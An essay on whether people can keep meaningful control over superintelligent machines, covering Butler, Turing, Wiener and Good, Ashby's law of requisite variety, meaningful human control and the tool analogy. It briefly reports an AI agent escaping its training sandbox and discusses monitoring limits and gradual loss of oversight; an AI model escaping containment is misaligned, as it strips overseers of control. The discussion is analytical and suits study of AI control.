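# Whether humans can keep meaningful control over machines far more capable than themselves

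## The question, its history and the terms it needs

The control of superintelligence is a problem in the philosophy of technology, and by late 2026 it is also a practical one for the companies that build AI. The problem is whether people can direct a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow. Someone who uses a calculator to multiply two numbers can redo the sum on paper, but may have no such check after asking a far more capable machine to run a company or design its own successor. Without that check, it is not obvious what it means to direct the machine.

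AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra ("x-risk" is existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or to its whole future). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult he can trust, and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. He can interview the many applicants, set work trials and read references, but an applicant who means to rob him can do as well in all of these as one who means to help. The boy keeps every formal power, since he owns the company and signs the contract, but he can't tell what he is agreeing to. Cotra had in mind the way people train AI, by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them.

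### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the term, defined it slightly more loosely, referring to many very general fields of thought. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks thought little of Bostrom's book, but he explained that any definition has to mention many fields because computers have long beaten people in single ones, from arithmetic to chess.

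IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people lost no control over anything because the machine could only play chess. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch contrasted such machines with an ordinary person, who can drive a car, talk about almost anything, serve on a jury and plan for retirement. A machine with general superiority would also be better than its owner at judging whether the chess match was worth playing, and at persuading the owner to agree. Koch thought narrow machines could do harm too. One that existed only to maximise investment returns might start a war and profit from the fall in share prices. But people who understand the wider situation better than the machine does have at least a chance of noticing what it is doing.

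The capability gap is how far a machine's abilities exceed those of the people responsible for directing it, so it can shrink if people become more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want laboratories to limit this gap. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

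A machine could surpass people in the speed of its thinking or in its quality. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of thinking at high speed would bring a dog to any human insight. Given enough time, people could in principle retrace the steps of a weakly superhuman machine, but extra time might not help them follow a strongly superhuman one.

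A tool acts only as its user directs each use, while an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. A spell-checker is a tool. A program that is told to repair a website and decides which files to open and what to change is an agent. The difference is one of degree. Deep Blue was an agent of sorts because it chose its own chess moves, but people decided when it played and against whom. Agents can also choose steps that nobody wanted. Constantin reports that in September 2026 an AI agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which OpenAI was training it, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models.

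Alignment, which is easily confused with control, is the match between what a machine aims at and what people want of it. Suppose the boy with the company happens to hire an honest manager who runs it exactly as he would wish. The manager is aligned with him, but the boy is not in charge, because the manager could ignore any order or argue him out of it. A prisoner in a locked cell is the reverse case, under control but not aligned. Altman and Brockman accept the distinction, writing that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

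### From Butler to Good

The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that had evolved from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, shaped by their usefulness to people as living things are shaped by natural selection. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to us, well fed and probably better off than in the wild.

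In the letter, people lose their place by spending more and more of their lives tending machines they can't do without, not because the machines rebel. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, since he also imagined a fertile union between two steam engines, but his point about dependence holds either way.

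The standard reply to Butler was that a machine can do only what people tell it to do or, in a version that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, only what we know how to order it to perform. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) studied the transcripts of a radio series in which three pioneers of computing discussed Lovelace's remark. The physicist Douglas Hartree agreed with it, the mathematician Max Newman had reservations, and Alan Turing rejected it. Turing said that a machine does carry out its orders, but that we do not necessarily know what the consequences of those orders will be.

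Turing also asked in 1951 where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He said, in a passage that Wilks quotes, that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

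Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had more evidence than Butler. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, complained that people had dismissed Butler by assuming that whatever humans make must stay subject to them. That assumption was safer when machines supplied power but not thought. By 1960 a checkers program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

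Wiener's main concern was timing. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but if they need longer than the machine needs to finish its task, their criticism comes too late. Even a working way to stop the machine doesn't help if they learn too late that they need to use it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, a requirement now called alignment.

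Wiener also thought that slave-owners, who wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, could not have both in full, since clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman masters. The analogy doesn't prove much about machines, because a slave arrives with interests of his own and a machine may not. The AI researcher Peter Turney shared Wiener's suspicion in the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), but left it for further research. Wilks leaned the other way. Most religions have people worshipping their creator, so he found it at least as plausible that a superintelligence would think fondly of its creators, whatever their IQ.

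I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, gave the argument its modern form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

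Good's reasoning also requires that each improvement not make the next one much harder, a premise he did not supply. Bostrom later wrote this as dI/dt = O/R, meaning that intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill going into improving it (O) divided by the system's resistance to improvement (R). If the machine does the improving, O rises as I rises, and growth speeds up unless R rises as fast. Wilks dismissed the equation as decoration, which is fair in that nobody has a unit for O or R, but it does show what the two sides disagree about. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, but none was built by then.

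Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, has had less attention than the intelligence explosion. The proviso assumes that people already have some control, because to rely on the machine's instructions they need it to answer honestly and need to be able to recognise a bad answer. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had emphasised the machines' aims instead. He thought that whether people got utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Vinge, quoting the 1965 passage, thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

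### Where AI stands in December 2026

No publicly available model is a superintelligence, though the best ones exceed nearly everyone at some things. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes mathematics as in disarray. Even the leading models have uneven abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports results from an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Anthropic uses its new models to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involved,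 may be near. Ordinary office work is harder for the models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standard for staff; the two leaders averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer releases, and none met that standard. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, and still finds areas where the model falls well behind.

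### Three separate worries

People who fear superior machines may be afraid of losing control, losing dignity, or living beside machines that no longer need them. Writers often treat these fears as one, as Butler did when he imagined people as well-kept animals.

AI Impacts sets out the fear of losing control in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand them most decisions in which competence matters.
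3. The systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody handed over, by manipulating the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human values.

The main objection on the same page is that people already own software far superior to them, which makes many "decisions" on their behalf, and they do not seem any less powerful for it. That is true of nearly all software so far, but most of it was better in only one field and left people to choose what to use it for, as a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination. The objection applies to superintelligence only if people can still make those choices sensibly when the machine understands the full range of options and they don't. Accident is also not the only way people could lose control. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should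 Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) paraphrases Altman as saying in November 2026 that control could pass to AI "by accident or design".

People can lose control of a machine without feeling humbled by it or becoming unnecessary to it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner has lost control of his factory, but nobody would feel humbled by so stupid a machine, and people still have to supply it and keep it running.

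Turing's case illustrates how people could lose dignity while keeping control. His machines think better than people do, but they obey, and they depend on people to keep running. People hold the power switch and use it, but this doesn't restore their place as the best minds they know of.

A machine can stop needing people without being more capable than they are or escaping their control. A waterworks that drew its power from the river and made and fitted its own spare parts would need no attendants, but the town council could still shut it down at any time. Machines' independence from people would matter more if the council could not shut them down. Butler expected his machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. He saw that this might not last, since people had every interest in building machines that could reproduce without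 them.

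## What it means to be in control

Writers who warn that people will lose control of AI seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the result is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery, because he can't count on winning again. The definition has no fixed standard for "plausible" or "reliable". For example, sending someone to the Moon was not a plausible goal for most of history but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century.

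On this definition, being in control means choosing the goal as well as reaching it. A person who reliably gets what someone else picked for him is not in control, even if things turn out well.

Being in control requires four things, which a delivery company can illustrate. The company must be able to set goals and change them when they fail, for instance by sending parcels by rail when snow closes the road. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so that it hears about the snow, picks another route, tells the driver and then finds out what happened. It needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match the things that go wrong. Finally, its drivers' goals must be compatible with its own, at least where they affect the work. A driver can spend evenings learning the guitar, or not care whether the company wins more customers, without threatening the deliveries.

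People can be in control of something while leaving many of the decisions to others. A company does not decide when its driver changes gear, and a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues separate strategic decisions, which are long-term and often vague, from the tactical decisions that support them and the operational ones that carry them out. Keeping control at a higher level can even require giving it up at a lower one, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers will probably not get the discovery he hired them to make.

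Whether people control AI therefore depends on which people we mean, and at which level. This correction is useful, but it also makes it easy to become complacent. If machines take over the operational decisions and then the tactical ones, people can still believe they control the strategic ones. But strategy depends on reports from the lower levels, and a company whose depots all send in false figures is choosing its strategy without knowing its real situation.

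### Control of the machine and control of what matters

Most definitions of losing control to AI concern people's power to constrain the AI itself. Chin and colleagues point out that people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food, their friendships and products that work. People can keep the power to constrain an AI and still lose control over these things. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Somebody could presumably have unplugged it at any point, but the business still failed to make money, which was its aim.

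Machines can also reduce people's control without gaining any themselves. A court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer reliably find out who did what, even though no machine is running the court.

Chin and colleagues hope that, conversely, people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. A town that can't stop a river from flooding can still build on a hill. The hill works because the river doesn't try to reach the town. This kind of defence is much less promising against a superintelligence with aims of its own, which could affect most of what people care about. For the most capable machines, then, people probably can't be sure of controlling what they care about unless they also control the AI directly.

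### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The condition of requisite variety is based on a theorem that the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved in 1956, in a chapter that *Ashby Ch 11* condenses. His proof uses a two-player game. The first player makes a move that causes a disturbance. The second, the regulator, sees the move and responds, and the two moves together determine the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only one.

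In one example, the first player can push a clock's single hand to any of the 12 hours. The regulator can then leave the hand alone, move it on by four hours or move it on by eight. If the hand is at 12, 1, 2 or 3, the regulator leaves it there. It moves the hand on by eight hours from 4, 5, 6 or 7, and by four from 8, 9, 10 or 11. The hand always ends up at 12, 1, 2 or 3, so the regulator has narrowed 12 possible outcomes to 4.

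No cleverer strategy can do better. Any one response sends the 12 positions to 12 different places, so it can bring the hand to a given hour from only one of them. Three responses can bring it there from at most three. To deal with all 12 positions, the regulator has to put up with at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 final hours. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Taking logarithms is often more convenient because it turns the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V is variety. For the clock, this gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, enough to tell four outcomes apart. The regulator would need 12 responses to bring the hand back to 12 every time.

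The proof of Ashby's law assumes that no single response makes two different disturbances end in the same place. If a clock has a knob that resets the hand to 12 from any position, the regulator needs only that knob. A power switch works the same way, because it has much the same effect whatever the machine was doing. So Ashby's law does not imply that people need a separate response to everything a superintelligence might do before they can turn it off. Whether the machine would let them is a separate question, which researchers study with a model called the off-switch game. Turning the machine off also has a drawback, because people lose whatever useful work it was doing.

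A regulator also needs information about what it is responding to. All 12 responses are little use to someone who can't tell whether the hand is at 4 or at 7. Ashby said that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. People who supervise machines seem more likely to lack information than possible responses.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a further term, K, for buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to respond: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K. If the clock's hand could rest only at the even hours, it would have six positions instead of 12, and three responses could narrow those to two. A sandbox for an AI agent is a buffer because it limits what the agent can reach, so people don't need a response to everything the agent might try.

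In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) objected that Ashby's principle is "a limited tautology" rather than a general law, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways of controlling things. Ashby could have accepted "tautology", since he thought no experiment could overthrow the law. "Limited" matters more, because how much the law restricts people depends on how closely their situation resembles the clock, and someone who assumes a close resemblance may never look for a reset knob.

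Ashby's law sets a minimum for the number of outcomes, not for how bad they are. If the clock's owner is happy with any hour from 12 to 3, three responses are enough. So even if a superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses for, the law doesn't prove that they can't control it.

The law is more of a problem for people who check on machines too rarely. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies it to fleets of AI agents that choose their own steps. A single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for them, because the auditor acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof, which seems right, since nobody has counted the behaviours or the responses. Chin and colleagues give the everyday example of a thermostat that measures the room's temperature once a year.

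### Borrowing variety from a machine

The owner of the clock has only three responses, but he could get a machine that has all 12. Ashby showed that if a regulator can hold the outcome at any target, then whoever sets the target controls the outcome completely. So the owner only has to name a target, such as five. People heat their houses this way, by setting a dial and letting the thermostat adjust for the weather.

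An owner can use a machine to gain variety, meaning a wider range of possible responses, as long as the machine's only target is the one the owner sets. A machine with aims of its own is another source of disturbance, and the owner has only three moves to counter its 12. The owner must also be able to specify what he wants, which is easier for a simple system such as a clock than for a complex one such as an economy.

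Safeguards against the machine having other aims also make it less useful. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough to keep a house warm in a blizzard, but it won't if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Rules that hold a machine to its owner's goals usually reduce its effective variety, and with it some of the help the owner wanted. The delivery company faces the same trade-off when it decides how much discretion to give its drivers.

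### Meaningful human control

Chin and colleagues ask whether people get what they set out to get. The debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, was also about who would be responsible for the deaths. The campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately control decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had a detailed theory of what would make human control "meaningful" until *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one.

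Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first explained why a human presence is not enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but doesn't decide anything. For a better account, they turned to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both tests to machines and the people around them.

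Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not want to attack a building with children inside, the weapon must be able to detect the children and hold its fire. Good results so far do not show that a system meets the condition. Their example is an image classifier that learned to correctly distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

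Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the moral decisions are the commanders' job, while the commanders accept that job but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control, even though no one meant any harm.

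Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why he is clearly to blame. A system under meaningful human control also does not have to follow the wishes of the person nearest to it. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws, which reflect legislators' reasons, even when its passenger is in a hurry.

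A superintelligence might meet the tracking condition better than any present machine if it understood people's reasons well and acted on them. The tracing condition looks much harder to meet. The responsible person doesn't need to know how the machine works inside, but does need to know what it can do and what it might cause, which people would struggle to foresee in a machine far more capable than themselves. If the condition requires a good forecast of what the machine will do, no one could have meaningful control of a superintelligence, but someone might meet the condition with the help of strong buffers if it only requires knowing the limits of the damage.

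### Five cases

An airline passenger controls where she goes but none of the steps in getting there. She can't fly the plane, and she can't get off mid-flight if she changes her mind. Nearly all of her control comes before take-off, when she can still pick another airline or stay at home.

The pilot relies on machines in turn. When two planes are about to collide, he normally defers to the collision-avoidance system because there is no time to think, although he can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that part of his responsibility comes earlier, when he should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do. He can't check everything, so some of the responsibility passes to engineers, inspectors and mechanics. This partly answers Wiener's worry that people's criticism of a fast machine comes too late, since they can exercise some control beforehand, but only if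 they already know what to check.

A monarch may have ministers who are each abler than he is. Ashby wrote that even Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had a power of regulation of just "1 man-power", because one person can take in only so much. Every ruler has to rely on other people for the rest. To control a treasurer who understands finance better than he does, the monarch needs the power to dismiss the treasurer and a second person who understands finance and has no reason to take the treasurer's side. If every letter to the palace passes through one chancellor, the monarch may control nothing even though he keeps the crown and the right to sign.

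A patient under anaesthetic for three hours can't sense, decide or act, so she has no control loop during that time. Few people would say that she has lost control of her life. She decided to have the operation and could have refused it or asked another surgeon, and the surgeon must respect any instructions she left, such as a refusal of blood transfusions. She doesn't understand surgery, but she knows what the operation is for and can usually tell afterwards whether it worked. Her position would be very different if the anaesthetic had no end date, because she might never be able to check the result or make another decision.

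A dog with a kind owner has food, walks and a vet, and can get the door opened by barking. It has attainable goals and reliably achieves them, so it seems to meet the definition of control that Chin and colleagues give. If goals only have to be attainable, even a creature that has learned to want no more than its owner allows seems to be in control. They could reply that the dog can't set goals about the things that matter most, such as where it lives or whether it has puppies. This reply works only if setting goals includes being able to set goals the owner dislikes. The dog lacks what political philosophers call non-domination, or freedom from another's unchecked power.

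Suppose an official has full authority to reject any machine decision but must review 3,000 of them in an eight-hour day, which leaves 9.6 seconds for each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what supervisors need besides authority, including the skill and willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and an intervention that is practical given the time and effort it takes. The official can't understand a case in under ten seconds. Rejecting one probably also means writing down her reasons, while approving it takes a click, so in practice she can only approve.

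A supervisor who signs off on every decision a machine makes would have more control if she instead checked 30 decisions a day at random, for 16 minutes each, and could suspend the machine or change its rules when she found an error. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, she has about a 26% chance of examining a wrong one on any given day and about a 95% chance over ten days. This assumes that the errors are spread at random and that she recognises one when she sees it.

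The law has not settled what people in her position must do. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are a poor fit for agents, which their makers intend to work largely on their own. The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

Formal power is a poor guide to who is in control in these cases. The official and the monarch with one chancellor have almost no effect on what happens, even though they can veto anything. The patient can't act during the operation, yet she still gets what she chose. She picked the goal herself, understands enough to judge the result, could have called the operation off beforehand, and had other surgeons to turn to. The official can only call things off, and doesn't have the time to use that power well.

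These advantages can partly replace one another. The patient's weak grasp of surgery matters less because a second surgeon can judge the first. But the boy with the trillion-dollar company had every advantage except understanding and was still helpless. More applicants would not have helped him. People who want a second opinion on a superintelligence may have to get it from another machine they understand no better, so understanding looks like the hardest advantage to keep or replace.

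People can also gradually lose the practical ability to stop a machine while keeping the formal authority to do so. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on one machine could still switch it off, but no government would accept the consequences. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small delegations, describe how a country might become this dependent.

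### Whether people should want control over others

In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged the assumption, made in most of the literature, that more control over AI is better. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, and perhaps good in itself, but control over other people is usually bad, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he finds something distasteful in wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being, because of what that control would represent. Not controlling the robot might also be unsafe, so people who build one face a dilemma. He advises against making humanlike robots without a very strong reason, and recommends building AI that people can regard as an extension of their own agency, so that controlling it is a form of self-control.

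Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control. Even a jealous partner doesn't want to dictate how often the other blinks. People want considerable control over AI, and considerable control over other people is often unobjectionable. Employers, teachers and heads of research projects have it and would be doing their jobs badly if they didn't use it, though only within the limits of their role. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not choose the pupil's friends.

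Vacek is right about complete control, and his point applies to the delivery company, which doesn't want to steer the truck. The comparison with employers is weaker, because employees agree to the job, receive wages and can resign, and none of this is true of a machine. Children haven't agreed to anything either, but parents are supposed to loosen their control as the child grows up, so parenthood is a poor model for controlling a machine that is already more capable than its owners. Nyholm's objection has little force for a superintelligence in a data centre that has no face or humanlike manner. But if such a machine turned out to have feelings, the objection would no longer be about symbols, and people would have a moral reason to loosen the control they were keeping for their own safety.

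## Tools that add strength and tools that add thought

A tower crane is far stronger than its operator, yet nobody on a building site worries about which of them is in charge. Many people who expect to stay in control of superintelligence reason from cases like this one:

1. Machines far stronger than people have left people in charge.
2. Intellect is another capacity that machines can supply, as they already supply strength.
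3. So machines far more intelligent than people will leave people in charge too.

This is an argument from analogy, so the conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Its strength depends largely on why people have stayed in charge of strong machines and whether the same reason applies to intelligent ones.

### The case for the analogy

"AI is not replacing people, it's basically giving them power tools," said Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *Frontiers of AI and Computing* (2025), a public conversation with Yann LeCun, then at Meta (quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*). A power drill saves a carpenter effort, but the carpenter still decides where to drill. LeCun preferred to compare future AI to a staff of assistants smarter than their boss.

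The engineer Douglas Engelbart had worked out a fuller version decades earlier in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He imagined an architect working at a large screen with a computer "clerk". The architect enters a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch walls, and the clerk redraws the building. When he asks about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect does the designing throughout, and does it better than he could with a pencil.

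Engelbart thought that people had been extending their minds in this way for centuries. Someone who writes a complicated memo relies on language, training and successive drafts, and could not do the same work in their head. He borrowed Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" for such aids, and held that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools and methods. This supports the second premise, because if thinking has always happened partly outside the head, a machine that thinks looks like one more aid.

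But calling the whole system intelligent leaves open which part directs the rest. Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for the ability to plan the work, select the smaller steps and supervise them. In his example, the architect has it. An AI agent also has some executive capability, and nothing in Engelbart's theory guarantees that the person keeps the larger share.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider also wanted computers to take over the drudgery of thinking. He recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he proposed that computers do this preparation while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

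Licklider, who is often grouped with the optimists, thought a computer was different from a power tool. With older machines, he wrote, the operator supplied the initiative and the direction, and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. He compared the new partnership to that of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The partnership might last 10 years or 500. In 1960 he already knew of large computer systems whose operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mostly doing the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

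### Why strong machines left people in charge

The first premise is broadly true, although it matters who "people" are. Norbert Wiener pointed out that no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The steam shovel left somebody in charge, but not the labourer. In *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, Wiener said that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he added that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar work.

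Wiener was writing about what people can sell, which is a separate question from what they can control. A clerk may lose his job to a machine that his employer controls completely. But Wiener's contrast raises a problem for the analogy. When machines reduced the value of human strength, people still had judgement, which they used both to earn a living and to run the machines. If machines reduce the value of human judgement too, it is hard to name a third human capacity that could serve both purposes. Wiener himself expected some skilled scientists and administrators to survive the second revolution, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first.

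People stayed in charge of strong machines because being able to lift a steel beam doesn't help in deciding where it should go. A crane takes over none of the abilities its operator needs to direct it. People have even managed to direct stronger animals that have aims of their own, such as horses and elephants, largely because people could plan further ahead. These cases weaken the analogy with superintelligence, because in nearly all of them the more intelligent party directed the stronger one, and a superintelligence would be more intelligent than people.

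Vinge drew the same conclusion in 1993. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits did not design people, whereas people design their machines and can at least try to choose what the machines aim at. A machine can also far outperform people at a task without having any projects of its own, as chess programs do. So Vinge's comparison counts against the tool analogy only if a superintelligence would have aims that differ from ours, and he did not argue for that in this passage.

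A rabbit has little control over its life even when its keeper's aims don't conflict with its own. Suppose someone devotes her life to serving a rabbit. She has to decide whether it should live in a hutch or a field, and whether to have a tumour removed, because the rabbit can't understand these choices. She can only guess what it would want from the few signs it gives. She serves it faithfully, but she makes nearly all of its important decisions. A machine whose only aim was to help people might end up making nearly all of their important decisions too.

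### Choosing ends and working out means

Defenders of the analogy can answer that people will choose the ends and machines will work out the means. This division is clear on a building site, where the site manager decides what to lift, where to put it and why, and the crane supplies the force. With a thinking machine, it is less clear which decisions are left for people to make.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install software and fix problems that come up. The user says what she wants and the machine chooses the steps. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, and also asked it to start a profitable business. In the first request, Mollick left even the choice of task to the machine, which a crane operator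 cannot do with a crane, though he could still stop it and decide whether he was impressed.

People also choose their goals partly based on the means they have. Licklider admitted that what he chose to attempt had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work it would take. So whoever works out what is feasible, and how much work it would take, has some influence over the goal. If a hospital board asks a machine for ways to shorten waiting times and receives three proposals, the board chooses among them, but the machine has already ruled out every other option. The board could ask for the full list, but for a hard problem it might be too long for anyone to read.

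Choices about means can also contain choices about ends. Suppose six patients are ready for surgery at the same time and the hospital has one operating theatre. Five of them need an hour each and the sixth needs five hours. If the surgeon starts with the long operation, the patients wait an average of 5 hours and 50 minutes. If she leaves it until last, the average falls to 2 hours and 30 minutes, but the patient with the most serious operation waits five hours instead of none. A machine instructed to minimise the average wait will choose the second order every time. In following its instructions, it also settles a question of fairness that the hospital's board may not have noticed.

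Wiener gave a more alarming example in his 1960 paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*. A machine that plays a war game by the wrong rules for victory might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", even national survival. People often can't state the right rules in advance, because they don't know everything they want until they see what they are getting. Engelbart's architect keeps moving walls and looking at the result, and his list of requirements grows as he works. An architect who hands over the whole design and sees only the finished version has fewer chances to learn what he wants.

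Still, people let experts decide how to do things all the time and remain in charge. Someone who can't design a house can still commission one, walk through the finished rooms and complain. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar general argument in The Technium's *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*. If AI systems make decisions that people dislike, people will change the algorithms, as they correct other machines. He called it "an engineering problem" and expected steady, non-exponential progress to leave decades to work on it. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, so that part of his argument is weak. The rest is sound for decisions whose faults people can see. The hospital board would correct its schedule if someone counted how long the serious cases were waiting, but would have no reason to if everyone looked only at the average.

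### Whether people still add anything

A crane needs an operator because it can't do the job alone. If a thinking machine works better without its human partner, the partner stays only as long as somebody insists on keeping one. Researchers have tested whether people still improve the machine's results, and the longest record of such tests comes from chess.

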